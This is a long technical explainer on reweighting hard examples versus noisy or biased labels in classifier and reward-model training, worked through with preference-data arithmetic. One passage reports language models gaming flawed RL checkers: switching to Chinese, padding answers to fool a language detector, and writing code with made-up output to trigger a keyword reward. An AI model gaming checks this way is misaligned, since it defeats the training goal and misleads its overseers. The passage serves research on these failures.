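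A smaller experiment used artificial data in which each input had one feature that truly predicted the label, one that worked as a shortcut for most examples, and many irrelevant ones. Just Train Twice gave most of its extra weight to the flipped examples, and the classifier memorised them through the irrelevant features. The constrained adversary, which could use only a few features, upweighted only the minority for which the shortcut failed, because no rule with so few features could separate the flipped examples from the rest.

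Even with the constraint, the method needs some information about the groups. When the researchers tuned it for average accuracy, without any group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 69.3%, which was still higher than Just Train Twice's 62.7%.

### High-loss training that survived the noise

In a more recent experiment, training on high-loss examples worked even with a fair number of flipped labels. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) introduces CreDRO, which trains several networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. One network trains on only the half of each batch with the highest losses, another on the whole batch, and the rest on fractions in between.

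Wang and colleagues assigned random wrong labels to 10% or 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Their main test measured the chance that the networks' uncertainty was higher for an unfamiliar kind of image than for a familiar one. At 20% noise, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, CreDRO scored 88.9%, compared with 83.8% for a version that chose its training images at random instead of by loss.

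At 20% noise, the network trained on the high-loss half classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, compared with 83.8% for the network trained on everything. Averaged over its networks, CreDRO's lead over an ordinary ensemble was 1.1 points with clean labels, in a larger ensemble, 0.7 points at 10% noise, and 0.3 points at 20%. The benefit of high-loss training seems to shrink as more labels are flipped, though it was still positive at 20% noise.

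Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how losses change during training. They argue that wrongly labelled examples have erratic losses, while examples from under-represented groups have steadily high ones, so a rule that selects high losses picks the under-represented groups more consistently. This is hard to reconcile with the small-loss methods, which work because wrongly labelled examples tend to have high losses until the network memorises them. A flipped label stays the same across epochs, so a network that has learned the right class should keep giving it a high loss.

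Simple arithmetic may explain much of the result. If every wrong label lands in the high-loss half, 40% of that half is mislabelled at 20% noise. With ten classes, those mistakes are spread over nine wrong answers, so for a typical kind of image the right class still has about 60% of the labels and no wrong class has more than about 5%. Preference pairs have only one wrong answer, so the same selection would leave 60% of the labels for the better response and 40% for the worse one. At a flip rate of 25%, it would leave a tie. CreDRO's selection was also mild compared with worst-case training on the top tenth, or with repeating each mistake 50 times.

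Even if Wang and colleagues are right about steady losses, their explanation offers no protection against systematic error. A model that disagrees with labels favouring a worse but longer response is likely to keep disagreeing for the same reason. Limiting the adversary does not stop it from upweighting such labels either. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges in general terms that if the constrained adversary can still separate the mislabelled examples from the rest, it will upweight them and the model will memorise the errors.

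### How many flips preference training tolerates

Ordinary preference training is fairly robust to random label flips. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs and measured accuracy on held-out pairs. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

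Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, but this overstates how well the weaker results held up. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness kept 79% of its best accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 65%, keeping 79% of it leaves 51%. Guessing gets 50%, so the model has lost nearly everything it learned. Most of the other combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy.

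As the flip rate increased, the reward models' predictions moved towards 50/50, as the formula for random flips implies. At a flip rate of 30%, a preference that should be 95% shrinks to 68%. This makes it harder to tell from the loss which labels are wrong. A label for the worse response has 19 times the gradient weight of a label for the better one when the prediction is 95%, but only about twice the weight when it is 68%.

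*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) helps explain why some data tolerate more flips than others. It analyses DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps, treating the model's internal representations as two clusters of points, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart and there are enough examples, the error rate stays close to zero until the flip rate ε nears one half. For looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 16 times larger at 40% flips than at 10%.

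In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, was trained on statements that do or don't express a given attitude, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. The model's representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart when the attitude was a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between parties that can't communicate. They were much closer together when the attitude was a desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy began its steady decline at a lower flip rate. Separation also depends on the model. A version of the same model already trained to follow instructions separated the statements best and was the most robust to flipped labels, while a smaller model did worst on both.

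None of these experiments gave hard pairs extra weight beyond what the losses already do, and robustness under ordinary training doesn't automatically carry over to upweighting. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data are noisy. Suppose that a quarter of labels are flipped at random and that a first reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly, whether or not their labels were flipped. It will disagree with the recorded label on about 32% of pairs. Just Train Twice would repeat all of these, although roughly two-thirds would be flipped pairs that the model ranked correctly and only the rest correctly labeled pairs that it ranked wrongly.

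### Flips on close pairs

Im and Li also tested labeling mistakes that are more likely when two responses are close in quality. They divide the true reward gap by ω before converting it to a probability, so a larger ω means more mistakes, especially on close pairs. Their theoretical guarantee is almost the same as for uniform flips at a matching rate, and their experiments show similar trends.

When a scheme upweights uncertain examples, the effect of label errors depends heavily on where they fall. An entropy weight ignores the recorded label, so if flips are spread evenly over the data, their share of the total weight doesn't change. But mistakes on close calls are concentrated in the pairs that get the most weight. Suppose that half of the pairs have a true reward gap of 0.2, where 45% of labels favour the worse response, and the other half have a gap of 3, where 5% do. Overall, 25% of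 the labels are wrong. If a model predicts these probabilities correctly and training weights each pair by its entropy, wrong labels receive 36% of the weight. The ranking of responses doesn't change, but the weighting shifts training towards the pairs whose labels carry the least information.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the flip rate ε is known, training can correct for it without deciding which labels are wrong. The correction to the DPO loss described earlier is known as robust DPO, and comes from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2024). Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss, −log σ(m), at a margin of m. Reversing the label on the same pair changes the loss to ℓ(−m). The corrected loss is

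[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose m is the margin for the correct label. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is correct and the pair contributes the expression above. With probability ε, the label is flipped, and m and −m swap places in that expression. When the two cases are averaged, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and the coefficients of ℓ(m) add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. On average, training on the flipped labels with the corrected loss is therefore the same as training on clean labels with the ordinary loss.

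The gradient weight becomes

[(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, a pair at p = 0.1 has a weight of 1.03 and a pair at p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.23. The hard pair counts 4.6 times as much as the easy one, down from 9 times, so the correction partly undoes the logistic loss's upweighting of hard examples. In the example of 100 pairs with 10 flipped labels, the model now moves towards 100% for A instead of stopping at 90%.

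The weight never reaches zero, even for a pair the model already gets right with near certainty. With ε = 0.1, it stays above 0.125. A flexible model can therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by becoming more and more confident about individual pairs, including flipped ones, so training still has to stop early or penalise large changes.

The correction also needs the right flip rate ε, and assumes it is the same for every pair. In the region with 140 pairs, where 100 labels wrongly favour the longer response, correcting for a 10% flip rate raises the model's predicted preference for the longer response from 71% to 77%, because the formula treats some of the 40 correct labels as random flips.

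## What changes when the errors follow a rule?

If fewer than half of the labels flip at random, correct labels stay in the majority for every kind of pair. But when errors follow a rule, they can outnumber the correct labels where the rule favours the worse response, as they did in the 140-pair region.

A model that has fitted its data will mostly disagree with the less common label for a given kind of pair, so upweighting hard examples gives that label more weight. That label is wrong when annotators err at random, but it can be right when their errors follow a rule.

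Tests with artificial noise can miss this difference. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that language models are robust to synthetic label noise but not to human mistakes, because human mistakes are correlated with the text and a model may learn the pattern.

### One scheme, three outcomes

In an illustrative dataset of 200 preference pairs, the better response is longer in 100 pairs and shorter in the other 100. Annotators choose the longer response in 95% of the first group and in a share s of the second. A developer applies Just Train Twice with λ = 5, so each pair in the first reward model's error set counts five times in training the second model.

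In Case 1, s = 0.7 and the first model prefers the longer response in both halves. In the second half, it disagrees with the 30 bias-conflicting labels, all of which are correct. Upweighting raises their total weight from 30 to 150, against 70 for the mistaken labels, so the correct share of the weight rises from 30% to 68% and the second model prefers the shorter, better response. In the first half, upweighting raises the total weight of the five mistaken labels from 5 to 25, against 95 for the correct ones. The correct share there falls from 95% to 79%, which is still enough to keep the ranking right.

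**Case 2: s = 0.3.** Annotators still choose a worse response because it is longer, but less than half the time. The first model prefers the better response in both halves. In the second half, its list consists of the 30 pairs where an annotator chose the longer response. Upweighting these pairs raises the wrong labels' share from 30% to 68%, and the second model ranks the longer, worse response first.

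**In case 3, s = 0.3 and the first model uses only length.** The labels are the same as in case 2. The longer response wins 125 of the 200 pairs, so the model predicts that it wins every pair. In the second half, the model disagrees with all 70 correct labels and agrees with all 30 wrong ones. The correct labels there get a total weight of 350 and the wrong ones 30, so the correct labels' share of the weight rises from 70% to 92%. In the first half, their share falls to 79%, as before.

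In case 2, 82.5% of all labels are correct, compared with 62.5% in case 1, yet the scheme improves the results in case 1 and worsens them in case 2. The overall error rate also doesn't explain the difference between cases 2 and 3, because their labels are identical.

The result also depends on the multiplier, λ. With λ = 20, the five mistaken labels in the first half would have a total weight of 100, compared with 95 for the other labels, so the second model would prefer the shorter response there too. A multiplier that large would correct the bias in one half of case 1 but create the opposite bias in the other.

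### The preference that reweighting weakens

A small model shows what the three cases have in common. Let the reward margin of the longer response over the shorter one be

b + a when the longer response is better, and b − a when the shorter response is better

Here a is the coefficient for quality and b is the coefficient for length. With the original labels in case 1, the log odds of the longer response winning are ln(95/5) = 2.94 in the first half and ln(70/30) = 0.85 in the second. Half their sum gives b = 1.90, and half their difference gives a = 1.05. Because b is larger than a, the model prefers the longer response even when it is worse.

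The first model in case 1 prefers the longer response everywhere, so its list consists of every pair that the shorter response won. Counting these five times subtracts ln 5, or 1.61, from the log odds in both halves. The length coefficient falls by 1.61 and the quality coefficient stays where it was. In case 2 the first model follows quality instead. Its list consists of every pair that the worse response won, and the same 1.61 comes off the quality coefficient:

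| | Quality coefficient, before → after | Length coefficient, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1.05 → 1.05 | 1.90 → 0.29 |
| Case 2 | 1.90 → 0.29 | 1.05 → 1.05 |
| Case 3 | 1.90 → 1.90 | 1.05 → −0.56 |

Repeating the examples that a first model got wrong weakens whatever preference that model was following. The second model relies less on length if the first followed length, but it also relies less on quality if the first had already learned to judge quality. In case 3 the correction overshoots, and the second model would choose the shorter of two equally good responses.

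By the same arithmetic, updating the list can make the next model worse. The second model in case 1 prefers the better response in both halves. If the developer replaces the old list with this model's mistakes, the 70 wrong labels in the second half have a total weight of 350, against 30 for the correct ones, and the quality coefficient drops from 1.05 to −0.56. A third model trained on that list would choose the worse of two equally long responses. This may partly explain why Just Train Twice did worse on Waterbirds when its list was recomputed more often.

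### Focal loss keeps the majority's order

Just Train Twice can rank a minority label first, but focal loss can't, because its weights change with the model's predictions. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that, for any γ, the prediction that minimises focal loss ranks the most common label first. With two possible labels, that prediction also gives the more common label a probability below its true share, unless the labels are split evenly or are all the same.

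They also give the exact relation between the two. If the model's best-fitting probability for a label is v, the true share of that label is

h(v) / [h(v) + h(1 − v)], where h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v]

When the true share is 80%, the fitted probability is 0.63 with γ = 2 and about 0.56 with γ = 5. No value of γ brings it below 0.5.

In case 1, focal loss with γ = 2 gives fitted probabilities of 75% and 58% where the shares are 95% and 70%. The length coefficient is then 0.71 and the quality coefficient 0.39. Both are about 37% of their values under the logistic loss, so the predictions are less confident. The ratio of the coefficients is 1.81 under either loss, so the model gives length the same weight relative to quality.

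The smaller rewards may not help much later either. When a developer trains a chatbot against a reward model, dividing all rewards by 2.7 has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for drifting from the original model by 2.7. If the chatbot then improves too slowly and the developer lowers the penalty, the original preference for length returns.

These results apply to a model that reaches the minimum of the loss and has enough freedom to fit both halves. If a model has to compromise between many kinds of pair, focal loss also changes which kinds it fits best, and the ratio can change. Large networks may also not reach the minimum. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived a correction that should recover the true shares from the output of a model trained with focal loss. It improved the confidence estimates of networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but worsened those of networks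 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks had overfitted their labels and were already overconfident, which offset the underconfidence that focal loss causes.

### How uncertainty weights can amplify a bias

Weights based on entropy or ensemble disagreement can't change which label has the majority within a region. They can still strengthen a bias if annotators rely on the rule mostly for pairs with uncertain model predictions and the model uses the same parameters for those pairs as for others.

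Suppose that 20% of pairs are near-ties, in which annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time. The other 80% have a clear winner, which annotators choose 95% of the time regardless of length, and the winner is the longer response in half of these pairs. A model with one coefficient for quality and one for length can't favor longer responses only in the near-ties, so ordinary training produces a compromise length coefficient of 0.47. This gives the longer response a 62% chance of being chosen in a near-tie.

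Weighting by entropy makes each near-tie count about three times as much as a clear pair. This raises the length coefficient to 0.67 and the model's probability for the longer response in a near-tie to 66%. The bias also spreads to pairs where annotators never showed it. When the shorter response is clearly better, the model's probability for the longer one rises from 7.1% to 7.8%, while the annotators chose it 5% of the time. The change is small in any one pair, but a chatbot trained against these rewards would get the extra reward for length on every prompt.

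Reversing the first condition reverses the effect. If annotators rely on length mainly in pairs where the model's prediction has low entropy, entropy weights reduce that habit's influence on training.

The second condition concerns misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches the real pattern. Active learning lets a model choose which examples people label next, so its training data are skewed towards certain inputs. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) gives an example in which this skew did no harm to a model of the right form but made a model of the wrong form generalise much worse. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) adds that training data can't remove the error due to misspecification, but an unrepresentative sample can multiply its effect.

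Very flexible models are less affected, since each example mostly changes their predictions for similar inputs. For such models, *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that correcting for the skew during training could be useless or even harmful. A reward model built on a language model probably lies between the two extremes. It can treat near-ties separately, but it can also easily apply a simple cue like length to every input.

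In active learning, the model also affects which examples get labeled. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, distinguishes two ways that asking about uncertain examples could backfire. The first, exposure, is that the model collects more wrong labels because annotators err more often near the boundary between two answers. The second, location, is that wrong labels may do more damage when concentrated near that boundary than when the same number are scattered. The near-tie example is mainly a problem of location, since it would persist even if annotators made the same total number of mistakes.

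### Memorisation, early stopping and small models

The three cases depend on example weights having a lasting effect, and in large networks they often don't. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of the weights faded as training went on in networks without regularisation (any technique that discourages extreme solutions). A network that can fit every training label eventually does, whether a label is counted once or five times. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which weights move the boundary between classes early in training, but networks with different weights later approach similar solutions.

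If the second model memorises all 200 pairs, both the repair in case 1 and the damage in case 2 may largely disappear. Byrd and Lipton restored some of the example weights' influence by penalising large parameters or using batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, had no such effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that early stopping and strong regularisation both keep the network from separating the training data completely, and warns that the restored influence may not improve generalisation. Reward models commonly train for only a few epochs, so the example weights probably matter.

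Early stopping also affects which preference the first model follows when the developer makes the list. If the model learns length before quality, stopping it early turns case 2 into case 3. If it learns quality first, early stopping doesn't change its list until it begins to memorise individual pairs.

A second model with too little capacity can't treat the two halves differently. If length were its only input, its preference for the longer response would depend only on the total weight of the labels favoring that response. In case 2 that total rises from 62.5% to 72%, so the bias grows. In case 1 it falls from 82.5% to 48.5%, so the model has almost no length preference, but it also can't learn about quality from the labels that reflect it.

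### Supervisors with the same accuracy and different mistakes

Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation are a good test of whether the type of mistake matters apart from its frequency. In these experiments, a large model (the student) learns from labels produced by a smaller, less accurate one (the supervisor). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In their experiments, the student often became more accurate than its supervisor.

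In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of these features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and on test questions it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then trained a student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

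They also compared several kinds of mistake at the same error rate across a range of language tasks. In one version they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, so every label on those prompts was wrong and there was no correct minority to upweight. Students copied these mistakes much faster than they copied a real small model's mistakes. With random flips, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

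In an extreme version, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict. A student trained on the supervisor's labels then closed only 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels, down from around 20%. Adding a loss term that encourages students to trust their own confident predictions closed 4.6% of the gap, compared with around 80% on the original tasks.

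Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account for linear students and squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent, E_in, and a part that it can't, E_out. For the simplest kind of student in their analysis,

supervisor's error = E_in + E_out

student's error = A + E_in

where A is the error that the student would have if its labels were perfect. The student filters out E_out and inherits E_in in full. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

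A student with limited capacity and plenty of data can't represent random flips, so they fall mostly into E_out. Any reward model that can tell a long response from a short one can represent a preference for length, so length bias falls into E_in. Making the student smaller doesn't necessarily help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proposes that the student needs a constraint tight enough to stop it from learning the supervisor's error but loose enough to let it learn the real pattern. There may be no such constraint for length bias, because length is a simpler pattern than quality.

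Evidence from real supervisors points the same way but is weaker. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained students with 7–9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1–3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students gained less when their mistakes overlapped more with their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the accuracy gap reduced the correlation to −0.35. Goel and colleagues note that they haven't shown causation.

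Schemes that look for hard examples have particular trouble with mistakes that the model and the labels share. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that train themselves, measures how much more often labels are wrong on questions the model already gets wrong than on those it gets right. A large difference means that training reinforces the model's existing mistakes. Because the model agrees with these wrong labels, their label probability is high, and neither focal loss nor Just Train Twice would upweight them.

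A model that learns from its own answers faces this problem. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested models on problems with 19- and 20-digit numbers. The models still performed well when random numbers of the right length replaced up to 80% of the training answers. They did worse when trained on their own answers than on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. Two random 20-digit numbers almost never match, so the right answer remains the most common one even when 80% of answers are wrong. But a model repeats its own mistakes, and these can outnumber the right answer.

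### More minority examples from a biased supervisor

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, come closest to testing the majority and minority argument. They trained only the last layer of pretrained image models. The supervisor learned from data with a shortcut, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and then labelled new images for the student. They varied how many of the new images broke the shortcut.

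More such images normally help, and they did when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. With a biased supervisor, however, the student improved on it less as the new images became more balanced. Their theory, which treats a regression problem, predicts a similar result, in which the benefit tends to fall with the square of the difference between the minority's share in the supervisor's data and its share in the student's. A simple explanation is that a biased supervisor tends to mislabel the extra images. Giving more weight to a neglected group helps only if most of its labels are correct.

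Liu, Dong and Lei then retrained the student on the images it was most confident about, using generalized cross-entropy, which also gives less weight to hard examples. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and setting. With a biased supervisor and balanced new images, selecting confident images mattered more than changing the loss. On Waterbirds, training on all the images instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while returning to the ordinary loss lowered it by 2.4. The confident subset contained fewer images where the shortcut fails.

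Favouring high-certainty examples therefore helped against a systematic error in the one study that tried it in this setting. Liu, Dong and Lei didn't try favouring uncertain examples, so their result doesn't show that doing so would cause equal harm. Their result also depends on the supervisor being wrong often enough in the minority group. When the labels in that group are accurate, as in the original Waterbirds data, upweighting the minority raises accuracy on the worst group.

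### Errors that a chatbot can learn to trigger

Systematic errors become more serious when a model generates the answers it is judged on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and used it to train two language models.

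Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The effects of systematic errors varied greatly with their direction. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. One model learned to get around this by answering in Chinese, and the other by padding its answers with repeated words that caused the language detector to err. Both went on to learn the sums.

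Checkers that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", one model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the keyword was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code and make up the output, whereas an answer that begins with "Certainly" can still contain sound arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the triggering behaviour was at the start and on whether it usually accompanied correct answers.

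The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the results. In another test, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, and the model's accuracy levelled off below its normal value. A second checker accepted only the half of that range on one side of the true answer. It made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, because it consistently pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

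*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, similarly concludes that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study it cites, a model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. But random errors sometimes did more harm. Another model in the same study collapsed at 30%, and in a different study, flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

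A reward model that scores longer answers higher works like a checker that accepts too much, because a chatbot can always write a longer answer. The comparison doesn't extend to the reward model's own training. The preference dataset is fixed beforehand, so the reward model can't increase its exposure to mislabeled pairs the way a chatbot can increase its reward. The feedback starts only when the chatbot trains against the finished reward model, after any upweighting has already strengthened or weakened the bias.

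### A "systematic shift" that reverses no preference

One study of preference data seems to contradict all this. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on graded ratings, which record which response is better and by how much. When they corrupted the ratings, the models were much more robust to "systematic shift noise" than to random noise.

The ratings run from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. Under the systematic shift, a corrupted rating moves one level up or down with equal probability. Under random noise, a rating drawn evenly from all seven levels replaces it. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models:

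| Share of ratings corrupted | Systematic shift | Random rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Corrupting every rating by the systematic shift left accuracy unchanged. This is less surprising given that the shift never reverses a preference, since a rating of 1 can become 0 or 2 but never −1. The shift turns some slight preferences into ties and all ties into slight preferences. By contrast, replacing a rating with a random one reverses the preference three times out of seven, so randomizing half of the ratings reverses about a fifth of the preferences.

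Afsharrad and colleagues intend the shift to represent annotators who consistently overstate or understate how strong their preferences are. But the direction is chosen at random for each rating, regardless of what either response is like, so the errors cancel over many similar pairs. As far as length bias is concerned, this is a mild form of random noise. A closer test would always shift ratings towards the longer response. Ties would then become wins for the longer response, slight preferences for the shorter response would become ties, and collecting more ratings would not average out the error.

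## Can difficulty tell a rare correct label from a mistaken one?

A hard example may have a rare correct label that contradicts a shortcut the model has learned, or it may be mislabeled. Methods for dataset bias, such as Just Train Twice, upweight hard examples, while methods for noisy labels, such as Co-teaching, discard them. Ahn and Yun call the two remedies exact opposites and note that few earlier studies had dealt with both problems at once.

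### A network trained to rely on the shortcut

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning from Failure* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real task. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images without this link. A network trained on the linked images to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the digits did not interfere with learning the colour.

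Harmful shortcuts also show up in the training loss. The loss on images that fit the shortcut quickly falls to near zero. On the other images, the loss rises at first and starts to fall only after the network has learned the easy ones.

Learning from Failure exploits this by training two networks side by side. For each batch of examples, it does the following:

1. Update a biased network, B, with generalized cross-entropy, which strengthens B's early reliance on the shortcut.
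2. Compute each example's relative difficulty, W = loss of B / (loss of B + loss of D), where D is the network that the developer wants to keep and both losses are logistic.
3. Update D with the logistic loss multiplied by W.

Suppose B assigns 95% probability to an ordinary image's label and D assigns 80%. The losses are 0.05 and 0.22, so W is 0.19. For a digit in an unusual colour, B might assign the correct label 5% and D 50%, which makes W 0.81. When 99.5% of the training images fitted the shortcut, the method raised accuracy on coloured digits from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CIFAR-10 images where each class had its own typical kind of visual corruption, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 31.7%.

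The weights are reliable only to the extent that B is biased. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that even a few bias-conflicting images teach B something about the real task, which makes their weights less distinct from those of other images. When they removed 80% of the bias-conflicting images from B's training data and left D's data alone, D's accuracy on coloured digits rose from 58.5% to 81.6%. That experiment required knowing which images to remove. Their practical version briefly trains five biased networks and drops an image from B's data if at least three of them give its label a probability below 99%. On photographs of cats and dogs with fur colour as the shortcut, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. The need for a biased first model also separated case 3 from case 2 in the example of 200 preference pairs,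 where upweighting helped only if that model followed length and not quality.

All of this assumes that the unusual labels are correct. The researchers created most of these shortcuts by choosing or altering images, so the labels stayed correct even when, for example, a digit had the wrong colour. If a label has been flipped at random, both networks may give it a probability of 5%, which makes W 0.5. That is lower than the 0.81 for a correct unusual label, but flips can be much more common. If 1% of images are unusual and 9% have flipped labels, the flipped images get more than five times as much total weight as the unusual ones. Their W also rises towards 1 if D begins to memorise them.

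### Ahn and Yun's four kinds of image

Ahn and Yun combine the two problems, which gives four kinds of image. Their example is again the camel, usually photographed in the desert:

- **A camel in the desert labelled "camel".** This is the only kind that is easy to learn.
- **A camel in a forest labelled "camel".** Training should emphasise it.
- **A camel in the desert labelled "horse".** Training should discard or correct it.
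- **A camel in a forest labelled "horse".** This label also needs discarding or correcting.

The first experiment tested existing methods for reducing dataset bias on data with randomly flipped labels. As the flip rate rose, Learning from Failure on coloured digits and Just Train Twice on Waterbirds both began to perform worse than ordinary training. The scores these methods use to weight examples overlapped heavily between correctly labelled unusual images and wrongly labelled ordinary ones.

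Cleaning the labels first can remove rare correct examples along with the mistaken ones. On coloured digits with almost 5,000 wrong labels, most of the cleaning methods Ahn and Yun tried removed nearly all of the wrong labels but also the images in unusual colours. When the researchers gave every unusual image 50 times its normal weight, the methods kept many more of these images and still removed the wrong labels, because the extra weight made the unusual images easy to learn. This weighting is possible only when someone knows which images are unusual.

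So the upweighting has to come first, and it has to ignore the recorded labels. Ahn and Yun's method, DENEB (denoising after entropy-based debiasing), has three stages:

1. Train a "prejudice" network on everything for 5 or 10 epochs. After that, before each epoch, sort the examples by fitting bell curves to their losses, and train only on those that probably belong to the low-loss group. These are mostly correctly labelled images that fit the shortcut.
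2. Compute the entropy of the prejudice network's prediction for each image. A camel in the desert gets a confident prediction, and therefore low entropy, even if its label is "horse". A camel in a forest gets a less confident one.
3. Train a final network on batches that include each image with a probability proportional to its entropy, using a method for noisy labels. Generalized cross-entropy worked best.

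The table gives accuracy on test data without the shortcut. Unless the first column says otherwise, 10% of labels were subject to corruption. BAR is a set of photographs of actions such as climbing, and the shortcut is the setting. In the set of faces, the task is to identify gender and the shortcut is age.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Generalized cross-entropy | DENEB |
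|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 1% unusual | 39.24% | 29.87% | 63.24% | 19.52% | 91.81% |
| Coloured digits, 5% unusual, 50% corrupted | 70.13% | 57.97% | 77.16% | 73.45% | 94.55% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% unusual | 25.43% | 24.51% | 23.75% | 24.96% | 26.05% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% unusual, 50% corrupted | 31.86% | 29.68% | 24.52% | 30.72% | 35.32% |
| BAR | 54.37% | 53.62% | 55.67% | 56.39% | 62.30% |
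| Faces | 71.38% | 54.35% | 70.18% | 68.45% | 75.24% |

DENEB had the highest accuracy in every row, but its gain on coloured digits was unusually large. It gained 8 points over ordinary training on the photographs of actions and 4 on the photographs of faces, and its lead in the third row is within the variation between runs. Just Train Twice did surprisingly well on coloured digits, so upweighting by the recorded label does not always fail when some labels are wrong.

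*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Lee et al., 2022) gives a theoretical reason for using entropy. It analyses a linear model with two classes, many independent features and a label-flip rate η below one half. In this setting, the examples with the most uncertain predictions are mostly those that the shortcut can't classify. At most a fraction η of these examples have flipped labels, compared with more than η of the high-loss examples. The proof assumes that labels flip independently of an example's features, so it does not cover mistakes concentrated on examples that are hard to judge.

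### Wrong labels that agree with the shortcut

Both studies tested only symmetric noise, in which every wrong class is equally likely. Such noise almost never produces the mistake that matters for length bias, a wrong label that agrees with the shortcut. Ahn and Yun's first dataset has 54,000 coloured digits, of which about 540 have an unusual colour. They picked 10% of the images at random and gave each a label drawn evenly from all ten digits. An unusual image therefore has a 1% chance of getting the label its colour suggests, which amounts to about five images in the whole dataset.

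In the region of 140 preference pairs, 100 labels wrongly favour the longer response. If a reward model learns length first, those 100 labels soon have a low loss, and DENEB's prejudice network would train on them as if they were correct. It would then predict with some confidence that the longer response wins, so the whole region would appear less often in the final training. If the network had also learned something about quality, it would be less certain, and the region would appear more often. Either way, the wrong labels still outnumber the others 100 to 40, and generalized cross-entropy in the last stage favours them.

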